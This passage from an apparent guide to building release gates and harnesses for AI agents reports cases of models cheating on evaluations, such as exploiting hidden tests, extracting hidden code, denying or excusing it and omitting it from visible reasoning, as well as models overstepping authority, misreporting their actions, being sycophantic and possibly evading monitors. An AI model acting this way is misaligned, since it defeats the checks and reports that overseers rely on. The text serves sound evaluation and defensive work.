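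Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for reading its transcript. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but said it was permitted, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

The agent's visible reasoning is also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cheating cases, because the model itself determines when to reason at length. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Some models reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A reviewer should therefore check the agent's tool calls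 and the environment's logs first, and treat the reasoning as additional evidence.

### How to count a run with cheating

When a reviewer finds cheating in a run, the team has to decide how to count that run. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, described in the first section, the time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that decision. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

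METR's standard rule counts such runs as failures, which gave the lower figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. The higher figure is well beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the time horizon, so the resulting estimate of 71 hours was highly uncertain.

The standard rule makes sense for measuring honest performance, but in a gate for dangerous capabilities it makes a model that cheats more often look safer. METR judged that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement based partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied, and it did not rely on the low figure.

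The mail agent's engineers face the same choice. Suppose the harness records 3 leaks in 200 runs, but a reviewer finds that in 10 of the safe runs the agent opened the label file and then avoided the addresses listed there. The unsafe rate is 1.5% if those 10 runs count as safe, 1.6% if the team excludes them and 6.5% if they count as unsafe. If the limit is 2%, the gate should hold the agent until the engineers move the labels out of its reach and rerun the 10 cases. If the company's rules forbid the agent to open such files, the original 10 runs are unsafe no matter how it handled the mail.

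METR also warns that the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Comparing the cheating rates of two versions of an agent is therefore fair only if both received the same instructions.

### What reviewers miss

Before relying on a monitor, the team should test it on transcripts with known faults. Suppose engineers mix 30 transcripts containing shortcuts into the mail agent's runs, and the monitor flags 27 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 98%. A monitor with a true sensitivity of 73% would flag 27 or more of the 30 only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 98% would flag 27 or fewer about as rarely.

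If the monitor then finds 9 invalid passes among the real runs, the best estimate is that there are 10 in all (9 / 0.9). If its sensitivity were 73%, there would be about 12, and three would be undetected. Those three could change the release decision, since the gate allows only 4 unsafe runs. Even if the monitor flagged all 30 planted transcripts, its sensitivity could still be as low as 88%. If it flagged 270 out of 300, the interval would narrow to between 86% and 93%. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for such a test among the field's open questions. In their own example, they labelled a quarter of the transcripts.

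Planted faults test only whether the monitor finds the kinds of fault the engineers thought of. Dubois and colleagues built a model-based scanner for refusals after a keyword search proved too crude, because models refuse in many different words. The scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples. When the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents had abandoned the task and claimed it was impossible, so they widened their definition of a refusal. Subtle cheating is harder to define than refusal, so it is even more important to read a sample of unflagged transcripts.

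Reviewer models also make mistakes. Dubois and colleagues report that they sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of assessing it, or decline to analyse the content. The harness should record such a transcript as unread, because a missing finding could otherwise look like a clean result. Reviewers also report things that are not in the transcript, which is one reason to make them cite the relevant messages. In long transcripts, they may overlook something in the middle. Splitting the text into parts helps, but it can separate a rule at the beginning from the action that breaks it much later.

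Kirgis and colleagues respond to two objections that these weaknesses raise. One is that a model used to check another model needs checking itself. They reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps. This is plausible when the behaviour is a refusal or a download of a published solution, but their reviewers flagged many sound tasks in τ-Bench, which suggests that judging whether a test is fair remains difficult.

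The other objection is that the money spent on reading could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a transcript costs less than producing it, because the reviewer reads the whole transcript only a few times, whereas the agent processes its growing context at every step. The time people spend reading is harder to reduce. If AISI's 6,390 transcripts averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work. The mail agent's 200 short runs would take a few days, so its team can read them all and use the monitor as a second check.

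A monitor can also become less reliable as agents change. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR would be more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If a new version of the mail agent suddenly produces transcripts with no signs of misconduct, the team should plant faults in that version's transcripts and check whether the monitor still finds them.

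## Making the release decision and closing the ways round it

Once reviewers have dealt with the invalid passes, someone has to decide whether to release the agent. Even a sound evaluation can end in a false pass at this point, because people can release changes without putting them through the gate, or can alter the gate's rule, test cases or verdict.

### Ways round a sound test

The simplest way round the release decision is to exempt a change from testing. If a company tests only new models, a reworded instruction or an extra tool reaches customers untested. For example, the mail agent's engineers might add the line "always honour forwarding requests", thinking it a small service improvement, and make the agent far more likely to obey planted instructions.

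The released agent can also differ from the tested one in its model, prompt, tools or safeguards. When OpenAI needed to reduce GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, it first changed only the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. That removed much of the problem within hours, but a careless prompt edit could make an agent's behavior worse by as much, and just as quickly.

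A manager can move the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose the harness records 7 unsafe runs in 200, and the manager then decides that 4% is a reasonable limit. The gate now allows 8 unsafe runs, and the mail agent's chance of passing, even with a faultless harness, rises from 0.6% to 25%.

Engineers sometimes mute a failing test, perhaps because they believe it is faulty. The harness still runs the test, but the gate ignores the result. Suppose they mute every case in which the mail agent leaks data. In the first evaluation, a faultless harness flags about 10 of the 20 risky cases. With those 10 muted and the limit still at 4 unsafe runs, the agent has a 38% chance of passing the second evaluation. If 5 more cases fail and the engineers mute those too, its chance of passing the third is 97%.

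Averaging task and safety scores can hide a safety failure even if nobody has changed the test cases. Suppose a new version of the mail agent completes 98% of its tasks instead of 90%, but its share of safe runs drops from 99% to 95%. The average rises from 94.5% to 96.5%, although the agent leaks data five times as often.

A manager can also overrule the gate. Without a record of the override, the company can't later tell which agents were released without passing, or check whether they caused harm.

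### Submitting the agent until it passes

A team that gets a bad result can submit the same agent again. With the reach fault alone, the mail agent has a 24% chance of passing (23.75% before rounding). If the team submits it five times without changing it, and the results are independent, then

P(at least one pass) = 1 − (1 − 0.2375)⁵ ≈ 74%.

| Submissions | Faultless harness | Reach rate of 60% | Reach rate of 60% and sensitivity of 0.6 |
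|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 24% | 72% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 42% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 74% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Frequent testing is normal in development. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) analyses 574 runs of one benchmark over 52 days, about 11 a day, for a data-analysis agent at Meta. Those runs compared many configurations as the agent evolved, so they were not 574 attempts to get one agent released. If the mail agent's team made 574 attempts and needed only one pass, the unchanged agent would have a 97% chance of passing at least once, even with a faultless harness.

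The first remedy is to count every attempt. Five submissions of an unchanged agent amount to one evaluation of 1,000 runs, in which the 2% limit allows 20 unsafe runs. Even with the reach fault, the harness would record 30 unsafe runs on average, and the agent would pass only 1.6% of the time.

Pooling results doesn't work if the engineers have changed the agent between submissions, because the older results describe a different agent. But if changing one word resets the count, the team can keep submitting indefinitely. The company could instead allow five submissions and lower the limit for each to 2 unsafe runs. If none of the changes helped, the mail agent would have a 17% chance of passing at least once, instead of 74%. The stricter limit also fails some acceptable agents. Suppose an agent leaks half the time in only 4 of the 200 cases, a rate of 1%. It would always meet the old limit,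 but would fail the new one 31% of the time if every run reached the planted message.

The second remedy is to confirm a pass on unused cases. Engineers work on the cases that failed, and the agent may end up recognising those 20 messages without getting better at resisting planted instructions. Someone outside the team can hold back another 200 cases with the same mix of hazards and run them only after the agent has passed the first set. With up to five tries at the first set, the mail agent has an 18% chance of passing both that set and a single confirmation by luck (0.74 × 0.24), or 0.4% if the engineers have repaired the reach fault by the time of the confirmation. The confirmation set can be used only once. Its cases can then join the ordinary suite, and a failed confirmation counts as another attempt.

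### A decision procedure

For the mail agent, the company could make the decision as follows:

1. Before the first run, it writes down the hazards, the limit for each, the number of runs and submissions, and how the gate counts invalid runs. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives an example of a rule that came well before the result. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability dates from April 2025, and the company first applied it to a model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.
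2. It blocks the release if the agent fails on any severe hazard, whatever the other scores. OpenAI words its Critical threshold in a similar way, as two conditions of which either is enough. A model meets it by developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal.
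3. It holds the agent if evidence is missing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did this in August 2026 when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Less than a month later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.
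4. It approves an exact build: the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards, with a hash of every file it controls. The release software refuses anything else. A product name is too vague for this, since OpenAI released a model called GPT-6.1 Terra within a month of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.
5. It logs every run, including abandoned ones, along with every muted case, changed limit and override. Nobody can delete entries, and each muted case has an owner and an expiry date. In the public change log for Astra's system card, its report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2026) records that it corrected some health scores after finding a misconfigured evaluation.
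6. It retests the agent whenever part of the approved build changes, and at regular intervals in case the provider of a hosted model has changed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate safety report on an update to two models that kept their names, with sections on prompt injection and obeying restrictions.

The third step needs some judgement about what counts as missing. A lost log for one harmless message shouldn't delay a release, but the company has to decide that before it knows which logs are missing.

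### A worked design

The gate that Maiorano built for the marketing assistant carries out several of these steps. It can promote a build (PROMOTE), hold it for an engineer (HOLD) or reject it (ROLLBACK). It rejects a build if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold.

| Measure | PROMOTE requires | ROLLBACK below | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% | 91.5% |
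| Memory of the conversation | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | under 15 seconds | no clear line | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96% |
| Answers with evidence | 80% | 56% | 50% |

Maiorano set the thresholds before the four-week study, and a good score on one measure can't make up for a bad score on another. Every merge starts the tests, so no engineer has to decide whether a change is too small to matter. However, the system runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model, which the provider could change without a merge to start the tests. The team turns failures that the gate finds into new test cases, and the suite grew from 59 cases to 133.

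The case study can't show whether the safety limit works. The safety score never fell below 96%, so removing that measure changed no decision. The gate never issued a HOLD either, so nobody knows how strictly the engineers would have judged a borderline build of their own. No promoted build led to a ROLLBACK in a later run, but those runs used the same gate, so they would have missed the same faults.

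The 70% rule is too lenient for safety. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would only get a HOLD, the same result as one that answered slightly too slowly. The thresholds are based largely on what the system already achieved, with a margin. This makes sense for catching deterioration but doesn't establish how many failures customers can tolerate. For medical uses, Maiorano suggests raising the safety threshold to at least 99%.

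The gate also promoted two builds after diagnostic runs with only 13 cases. If all 13 had been safety tests, a build that failed 10% of such tests would have had a 25% chance of passing them all. A PROMOTE from a short run should not count as approval for release.

The published pseudocode wrongly treats a higher value as better for every measure. As written, it would reject a build with a response time of 8 seconds and promote one with 20 seconds. The working gate evidently did not do this, since it promoted a build at 8 seconds, but the mistake is easy to make and a reviewer could miss it.

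Maiorano had two people and a judge model assess 60 responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. The judge rejected 9 of the 40 responses that the gate's checks had accepted, some because they invented product features. One of the human reviewers agreed with the checks no more often than chance. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because 16 of the 20 responses that the checks had rejected were too slow, which nobody could tell from the text.

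### OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a GPT-4o update that had good test results but that some expert testers had doubts about. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it hadn't asked the testers to look for it or included it in the deployment evaluations. It launched the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

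The trial was a poor check on this fault. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had also added such ratings to the model's training as a reward. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the trial probably favoured the same tendency to agree that the training had strengthened.

OpenAI had also tested many of the update's changes separately before combining them. Each had looked beneficial, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. A company therefore can't approve a build just because it has approved every part.

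OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a very large number of users in the few days before it was rolled back. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It concluded that no launch is small, and promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the trial results look good.

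### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done.

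The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and other outlets relayed its details. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and described its actions inaccurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal did not name.

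NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but that OpenAI did not accept this improvement as compensation for the fault. The two may be related, since a model that persists with a difficult task may also persist past the limits of its authority. If the release gate had averaged them, the tendency it was meant to catch could have raised the model's score.

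This is good evidence that a large developer will hold back an important model because of how it behaved in tests. In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but misleading reports were now among its reasons for cancelling a launch. The press accounts give neither scores nor limits, so we can't tell whether OpenAI set the limits in advance.

This gap matters more for the next release. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it. Readers could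 tell which only if OpenAI published its limits and the scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour in use.

### Overrides, speed and binding gates

A gate that nobody can overrule has drawbacks. Suppose the mail agent in use leaks data in 5% of runs, and a new version leaks in 2.5%. The gate would block the new version for exceeding the 2% limit and leave customers with the worse agent. A faulty test can also delay a safe agent, and competitors may release theirs in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pause in August could put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic while both companies were preparing to go public. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Anthropic was days from its stock market debut and OpenAI was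 raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The tests don't have to take long. Maiorano's median run took less than seven minutes, and each extra case added about six seconds. At that rate, 1,000 runs of the mail agent would take about an hour and 40 minutes, though agents with longer tasks need far more time. The 519-question benchmark in She and Lin's study takes about three hours.

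She and Lin shortened it by running a fixed selection of questions that covered the full range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the estimated score differed from the full one by an average of 1.4 percentage points, which is accurate enough for daily work but too rough for a gate with a 2% limit. They also tried reusing old verdicts for questions that almost always passed or almost always failed, but this was less accurate for the same amount of testing. A safety gate can't reuse verdicts this way because it would miss a new leak in a case that used to be safe. The mail agent's team could use a short selection during development and the full suite for the release decision.

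The company should let people stop an agent that has passed its tests, but make it much harder to release one that has failed. Supporters of overrides can argue that people notice things the tests miss, as OpenAI's expert testers did. But those testers' judgement was a reason to hold the model, and OpenAI used its discretion to launch it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considered it OpenAI's biggest mistake to let automated evaluations and user trials overrule the testers. Commercial pressure also pushes managers towards release much more often than towards delay.

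For severe hazards, the gate should be binding. A team that removes a false flag after checking the records is not overriding the gate, because it then applies the same rule to the corrected result. The extra checking is a small burden compared with the harm of leaking customer data. The company can restrict the agent already in use if it is worse than the one on hold, for example by requiring a person to approve each outgoing message until a better version passes.

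Overrides make more sense for lesser faults, such as slow replies. Someone who is not responsible for the release date should sign each override before the release, recording the failed result, the reason, any extra safeguards and an expiry date. The company should also count overrides. If most holds end in one, either the limit is wrong or managers are ignoring a good limit. The company may then be justified in changing the limit, but only for the next release, because the team already knows how the current agent scored.

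## Testing the harness with agents that should fail

A binding gate is only useful if its harness can detect unsafe agents, and ordinary use rarely shows whether it can. For example, the marketing assistant's 38 runs did not show whether its safety tests could detect an unsafe agent. To find out, engineers have to run the harness on agents they already know should pass or fail.

Canary transcripts test the judge separately. A control agent goes through the whole process, from the fixtures to the gate, so it can also expose a fault between the parts, such as a gate that reads last week's results. The mail agent's team could use four kinds:

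| Control agent | What it does | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Ends every run without sending anything | Reject | The gate rewards inactivity |
| Constant-answer agent | Sends everyone the same polite acknowledgement | Reject | The scorer doesn't check whether a reply fits the message |
| Reference solution | Sends a reply that an expert wrote for that case | Approve | Some cases are impossible, or the scorer rejects good replies |
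| Seeded unsafe agents | Leak customer data in a known share of cases | Reject | The harness misses leaks |

The team should run them in this order. If the reference solution fails, for example, the harness may be rejecting everything, so its rejection of an unsafe agent means little.

### Agents that do nothing or always do the same

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a null agent that ended every conversation at once on τ-bench, a customer-service test. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the right state and, in some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain a required text. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable. If it is, a good agent looks up the ticket and declines, which leaves the database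 in the same state as if the agent had never read the request.

The null agent does nothing on every attempt, so it scores 38% however many attempts it gets. The 13 models that Kirgis and colleagues studied averaged 20.8% when they had to succeed five times in a row. If both scores come from the same version of the tasks, the null agent was more reliable than the average model.

The mail agent's gate should set a minimum score on ordinary messages and count runs that never open the planted message as untested. Without at least one of these rules, the gate will pass a null agent.

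The null-agent result comes from a wider review in which Zhu and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist covers whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test, whether an agent that passes has actually completed the task, and whether the benchmark's authors report its known weaknesses. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, an article about this work, reports severe issues in eight of ten popular benchmarks. Experts had to apply the checklist by hand, a step that other researchers automated in 2026.

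An agent that always gives the same answer exposes a related weakness, weak string matching. Zhu and colleagues point out that some τ-bench tasks require only a trivial text, such as "4", so an agent can pass by returning all the data it has. The mail agent could pass a similar check by listing every customer's balance.

Real agents also sometimes produce constant answers. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to change how a library website moves readers' notes between records. The program had to keep any notes that conflicted and report how many it could not move. The benchmark's test contained exactly one conflict, and the model's program passed by always reporting one failure, however many there were. Yao and colleagues do not claim that the model was gaming the test, because the instructions could be read as allowing some of what it did.

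### Correct solutions that fail

A passing reference solution shows that the tests accept at least one correct answer, but they may still reject others. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working solutions, even though professional developers had screened the tasks and each task came with a fix that passed. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those examined (about 82).

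OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks and solutions had entered models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later examined that benchmark too and reported that frontier models' pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

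Some later papers cite the audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence of the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions. Yao and colleagues did find that fault, concluding that 7.6% of the passing solutions they examined on SWE-bench Verified did not meet the task's requirements. But in a dangerous-capability test, only the rejection of working solutions can cause a false pass. This is relevant to OpenAI's own safety decisions because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework.

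The mail agent's team can check whether the scorer rejects correct replies by asking someone who has seen only the instructions to write a second set. If the scorer accepts the first set but rejects the second, it may be checking for the first author's wording.

### Seeded unsafe agents

In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) tested a gate with versions of a system he had deliberately made worse. The system used GPT-4.1 to sort support tickets into queues and decide which ones to escalate. He removed key safety constraints from the prompt in one version and changed how another version sorted the tickets. He then ran each version on 60 tickets from a customer-support dataset and 60 from an IT dataset. One policy check was whether the system asked a customer for a password.

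| Version | Policy compliance, customer support | Right queue, customer support | Policy compliance, IT | Right queue, IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 96.7% | 28.3% | 93.3% | 38.3% |
| No safety constraints | 0% | 35.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Altered sorting | 88.3% | 35.0% | 91.5% | 37.3% |

Removing the constraints reduced compliance by 0.97 on one dataset and 0.93 on the other, and the gate rejected the version without them both times. That version put slightly more tickets in the right queue than the original did, so a gate that measured only sorting accuracy would have scored the unsafe version higher.

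The gate also rejected the version with altered sorting, but this result is much harder to interpret because compliance on the IT tickets fell by only 2 percentage points. The published rates imply 4 violations in 60 tickets for the original and 5 in 59 for the altered version. If every ticket had the same chance of a violation, the original prompt would produce 5 or more violations in about 37% of runs. In separate runs on 200 IT tickets, compliance with an unchanged prompt varied by 2.5 percentage points.

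An ordinary revision of the prompt, which Maiorano did not intend as a fault, lowered average compliance by about 8 points on both datasets, as large a drop as the altered version caused on the customer-support tickets. Maiorano does not publish the gate's thresholds or report sending the unchanged prompt through it, so we can't tell whether the gate recognised the subtle fault or would have rejected almost anything. The experiment also tested a ticket-sorting prompt, not an agent with tools.

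A gate that rejects every agent would catch every seeded unsafe agent, so the team also has to submit safe agents, including several copies of a release it has good reason to trust. The people who operate the gate should not know which submissions are controls, or they may read those transcripts more carefully than usual. The release software should permanently block every seeded agent by its hash.

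### How obvious the seeded faults should be

A team that seeds only blatant faults can get false confidence in a bad harness. In the mail agent's worst harness, 60% of runs reach the planted message, the judge catches 60% of leaks, and a failure counts only if the judge flags a repeat as well. A case in which an agent always leaks therefore counts as a failure with probability (0.6 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.13. Suppose the team builds five seeded agents that always leak in some cases and never in the rest:

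| Cases in which the seeded agent leaks | Chance of passing a faultless harness | Chance of passing the harness with three faults |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0% | 21% |
| 20 | 0% | 89% |
| 10 | 0% | 99% |

The faulty harness almost always stops the agent that leaks in all 200 cases, but it would pass the actual mail agent more than 99.9% of the time. Only the seeded agents that leak in 20 cases or fewer would reveal this, so the team should include some agents whose unsafe rate is not far above the limit. Scripted agents are useful for this because engineers can set the rate exactly. But a script will not write like the real agent, so the team also needs seeded agents that use the production model and scaffold.

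Small prompt changes can produce more realistic faults than a script does. In one of Maiorano's examples, an update removed a single policy reminder, and the violation rate rose from 0% to 12%. An engineer could easily make the same mistake while shortening a prompt.

### What 20 rejections out of 20 can show

Suppose the gate rejects all 20 seeded agents. Its *miss rate*, the share of such agents that it would approve, may still be well above zero. The calculation used earlier for clean runs also gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate, *m*:

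(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

A gate that misses one unsafe agent in seven could therefore have this perfect record. If the gate had approved one of the 20 agents, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 22%. To get the bound below 5%, the team would need 59 seeded agents and no misses. At 200 cases per agent and six seconds per case, the runs would take about 20 hours, but designing 59 different agents would take far longer.

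The bound applies only to agents like those the team tested. Twenty copies of one faulty prompt test little more than a single seeded agent would. Dividing the 20 among the five hazards listed for the mail agent covers more kinds of fault, but it leaves only four agents per hazard, and the upper bound for any one hazard is then 53%.

### Why seeded faults may be easier to catch

People can seed only the faults they have thought of, and those are usually the faults they have written test cases for. If the mail agent's engineers never considered attachments, their suite won't check for leaks in attachments, and none of their seeded agents will leak data that way. The gate could then stop every seeded agent and still miss that leak in every release.

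Yao and colleagues provide some evidence that anticipated faults differ from real ones. They compared their program, TestJack, with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a coding benchmark before seeing any agent's work. SWE-ABS puts small deliberate errors into the reference solution and adds tests that catch them. On three benchmarks, these and other added tests caught only 9.9% of the faulty solutions that TestJack's full audit had found. TestJack itself found 13.4% when it read the task without seeing any solutions, and 72.4% when it had also examined a few of the agents' solutions to each task.

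The comparison covers errors in programs, and it treats TestJack's full audit as correct, which probably favours TestJack's own methods. It still suggests that many real faults are hard to predict from the task. A gate is therefore likely to perform better with seeded agents than with real ones.

The best remedy is to keep agents that were unintentionally unsafe. The mail agent's team could store every build it withdrew after a leak and submit those builds whenever the harness changes. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update would be a good control for a sycophancy test. This collection would also be biased, because it would contain only faults that somebody noticed. Someone outside the team can add new kinds of fault by designing seeded agents from the list of tools and permissions, without looking at the test cases.

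### Automated audits of the test cases

Seeded agents show that a harness has a fault but may not show where it is. Three programs from 2026 look for faults in the tasks and tests. Tu and colleagues found the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench with BenchGuard, which compares the four parts of each task in a single structured prompt. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA) for their audit of safety tasks. It gives an agent command-line tools to inspect the files. TestJack starts with a solution that has passed and tries to prove it wrong.

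| Program | What it examines | Share of known faults found | Share of findings that match known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard | Instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| ABA | The same parts and, optionally, transcripts | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| TestJack, cheaper version | Task description, reference solution, tests and an agent's passing solution | 72.4% | 49.2% |

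The BenchGuard and ABA figures can be compared because both programs used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for the same 24 faults, which experts had corrected in a set of 50 BIXBench tasks. A finding that matches none of the 24 may still be right. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models that Tu and colleagues tried noticed this, but the experts had not. Together, the five models found 83.3% of the 24 faults. Using several models seems to help more than choosing the better of the two programs.

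Wang and colleagues also checked 56 of ABA's major findings by hand and judged 73% correct, or 91% counting partly correct ones. These checks measure false alarms better than misses, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified allows a rough check on misses. When ABA read only the benchmark's task files, it flagged major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks and minor ones in another 36. OpenAI had found faults in about 82 of just 138 tasks. Unless the two audits used different standards, ABA missed about 25 of those 82 even if they included all 57 tasks it flagged. ABA generally finds more major faults when it can also read transcripts.

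TestJack's full audit lists the task's requirements, writes a test for each suspected violation, and keeps only tests that the reference solution passes. A second agent then checks whether the task requires the behaviour each test checks. Across five coding benchmarks, the full audit rejected 1,545 of the 4,487 solutions that had passed the benchmarks' own tests, or 34.4%. One rejected solution was supposed to add stored cover images to a music server but never created the database column to hold them. The benchmark's test had checked only one of six required behaviours.

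The cheaper version examines a sample of the solutions to each task and then runs the resulting tests on all the others. The 72.4% and 49.2% measure its agreement with the full audit, not with human experts. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unclear instructions. In 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, most models left out something that was in the reference solution but not in the instructions. Still, every rejection in the full audit comes with a test that anyone can rerun, so a sceptic doesn't have to rely on a model's opinion.

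The costs differ widely. BenchGuard's audit of 50 tasks with five models cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. TestJack's cheaper version cost $4,037 for 2,931 passing solutions, about $1.40 each, and its full audit cost about six and a half times as much. ABA's agent works through each task in several steps, so it presumably costs more per task than BenchGuard's single prompt.

All three would need changes to suit the mail agent. Tu and colleagues exclude open-ended conversation and agents with irreversible effects, such as sending real email, though a mock mail server avoids the second problem. TestJack needs a program that it can run again, but the mail agent's team could apply the same idea to stored records. When a reviewer found a requirement that no check covered, the team would write a new check and run it on the delivery logs of every earlier run.

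When an auditing program flags a case, a person should confirm the fault, and the team should then repair the case and run the agent on it again rather than simply delete it. Wang and colleagues found that removing flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. That may be a fair correction if the tasks were impossible. But in a safety suite, a case that the agent keeps failing may be a valid test, and about a quarter of ABA's major findings were not fully correct.

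### What an audit report should contain

ABA records each fault's type and severity, the files that prove it, why it matters and a suggested repair. A human auditor could use the same format. ABA rates severity by whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could produce a solution that the tests accept. For the mail agent, the auditor could ask whether five privacy specialists would agree on which replies are leaks.

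A list of faults does not tell the company how far it can trust the gate. An audit report on the mail agent's harness should also contain:

1. The exact versions of the harness, fixtures, judge and gate rule that the auditor tested, with hashes where possible.
2. Every control agent, the verdict that the auditor expected and the verdict that the gate gave. The auditor should record the expected verdicts before the runs.
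3. The miss rate for seeded unsafe agents and the rejection rate for safe ones, with 95% bounds and separate figures for each hazard.
4. The reach rate and the judge's sensitivity, because a gate can stop blatant agents even when both are poor.
5. The faults that the company has repaired, those it has not, and any earlier approvals that a fault may have affected.
6. What the auditor could not inspect, such as the weights of a rented judge, and who chose and paid the auditor.

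The fifth item is easy to overlook. If the auditor finds that the judge misses leaks in attachments, the company has to recheck both the next release and the agent customers already use.

### Who should be independent of whom

The people who design the seeded agents should be independent of those who write the test cases, because otherwise both groups may overlook the same hazards. Neither group should report to the person responsible for the release date. An independent auditor needs enough access to submit agents and read raw transcripts, because an auditor who sees only the company's summary can check little more than its calculations.

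Independence also matters when someone declares a test faulty. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to call SWE-bench Verified contaminated, since contamination can make rival models look better. The faults can be real even if OpenAI had such a reason, but a developer who can retire a test should publish enough evidence for others to check the decision. Within a company, the team whose agent failed a case should never decide alone that the case is invalid.

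If one model plays the agent, judges the runs and audits the harness, it may make the same mistake in all three roles. BenchGuard's results suggest that using models from several developers helps, but a person still has to check a sample of what none of them flagged.

### Legal duties to audit

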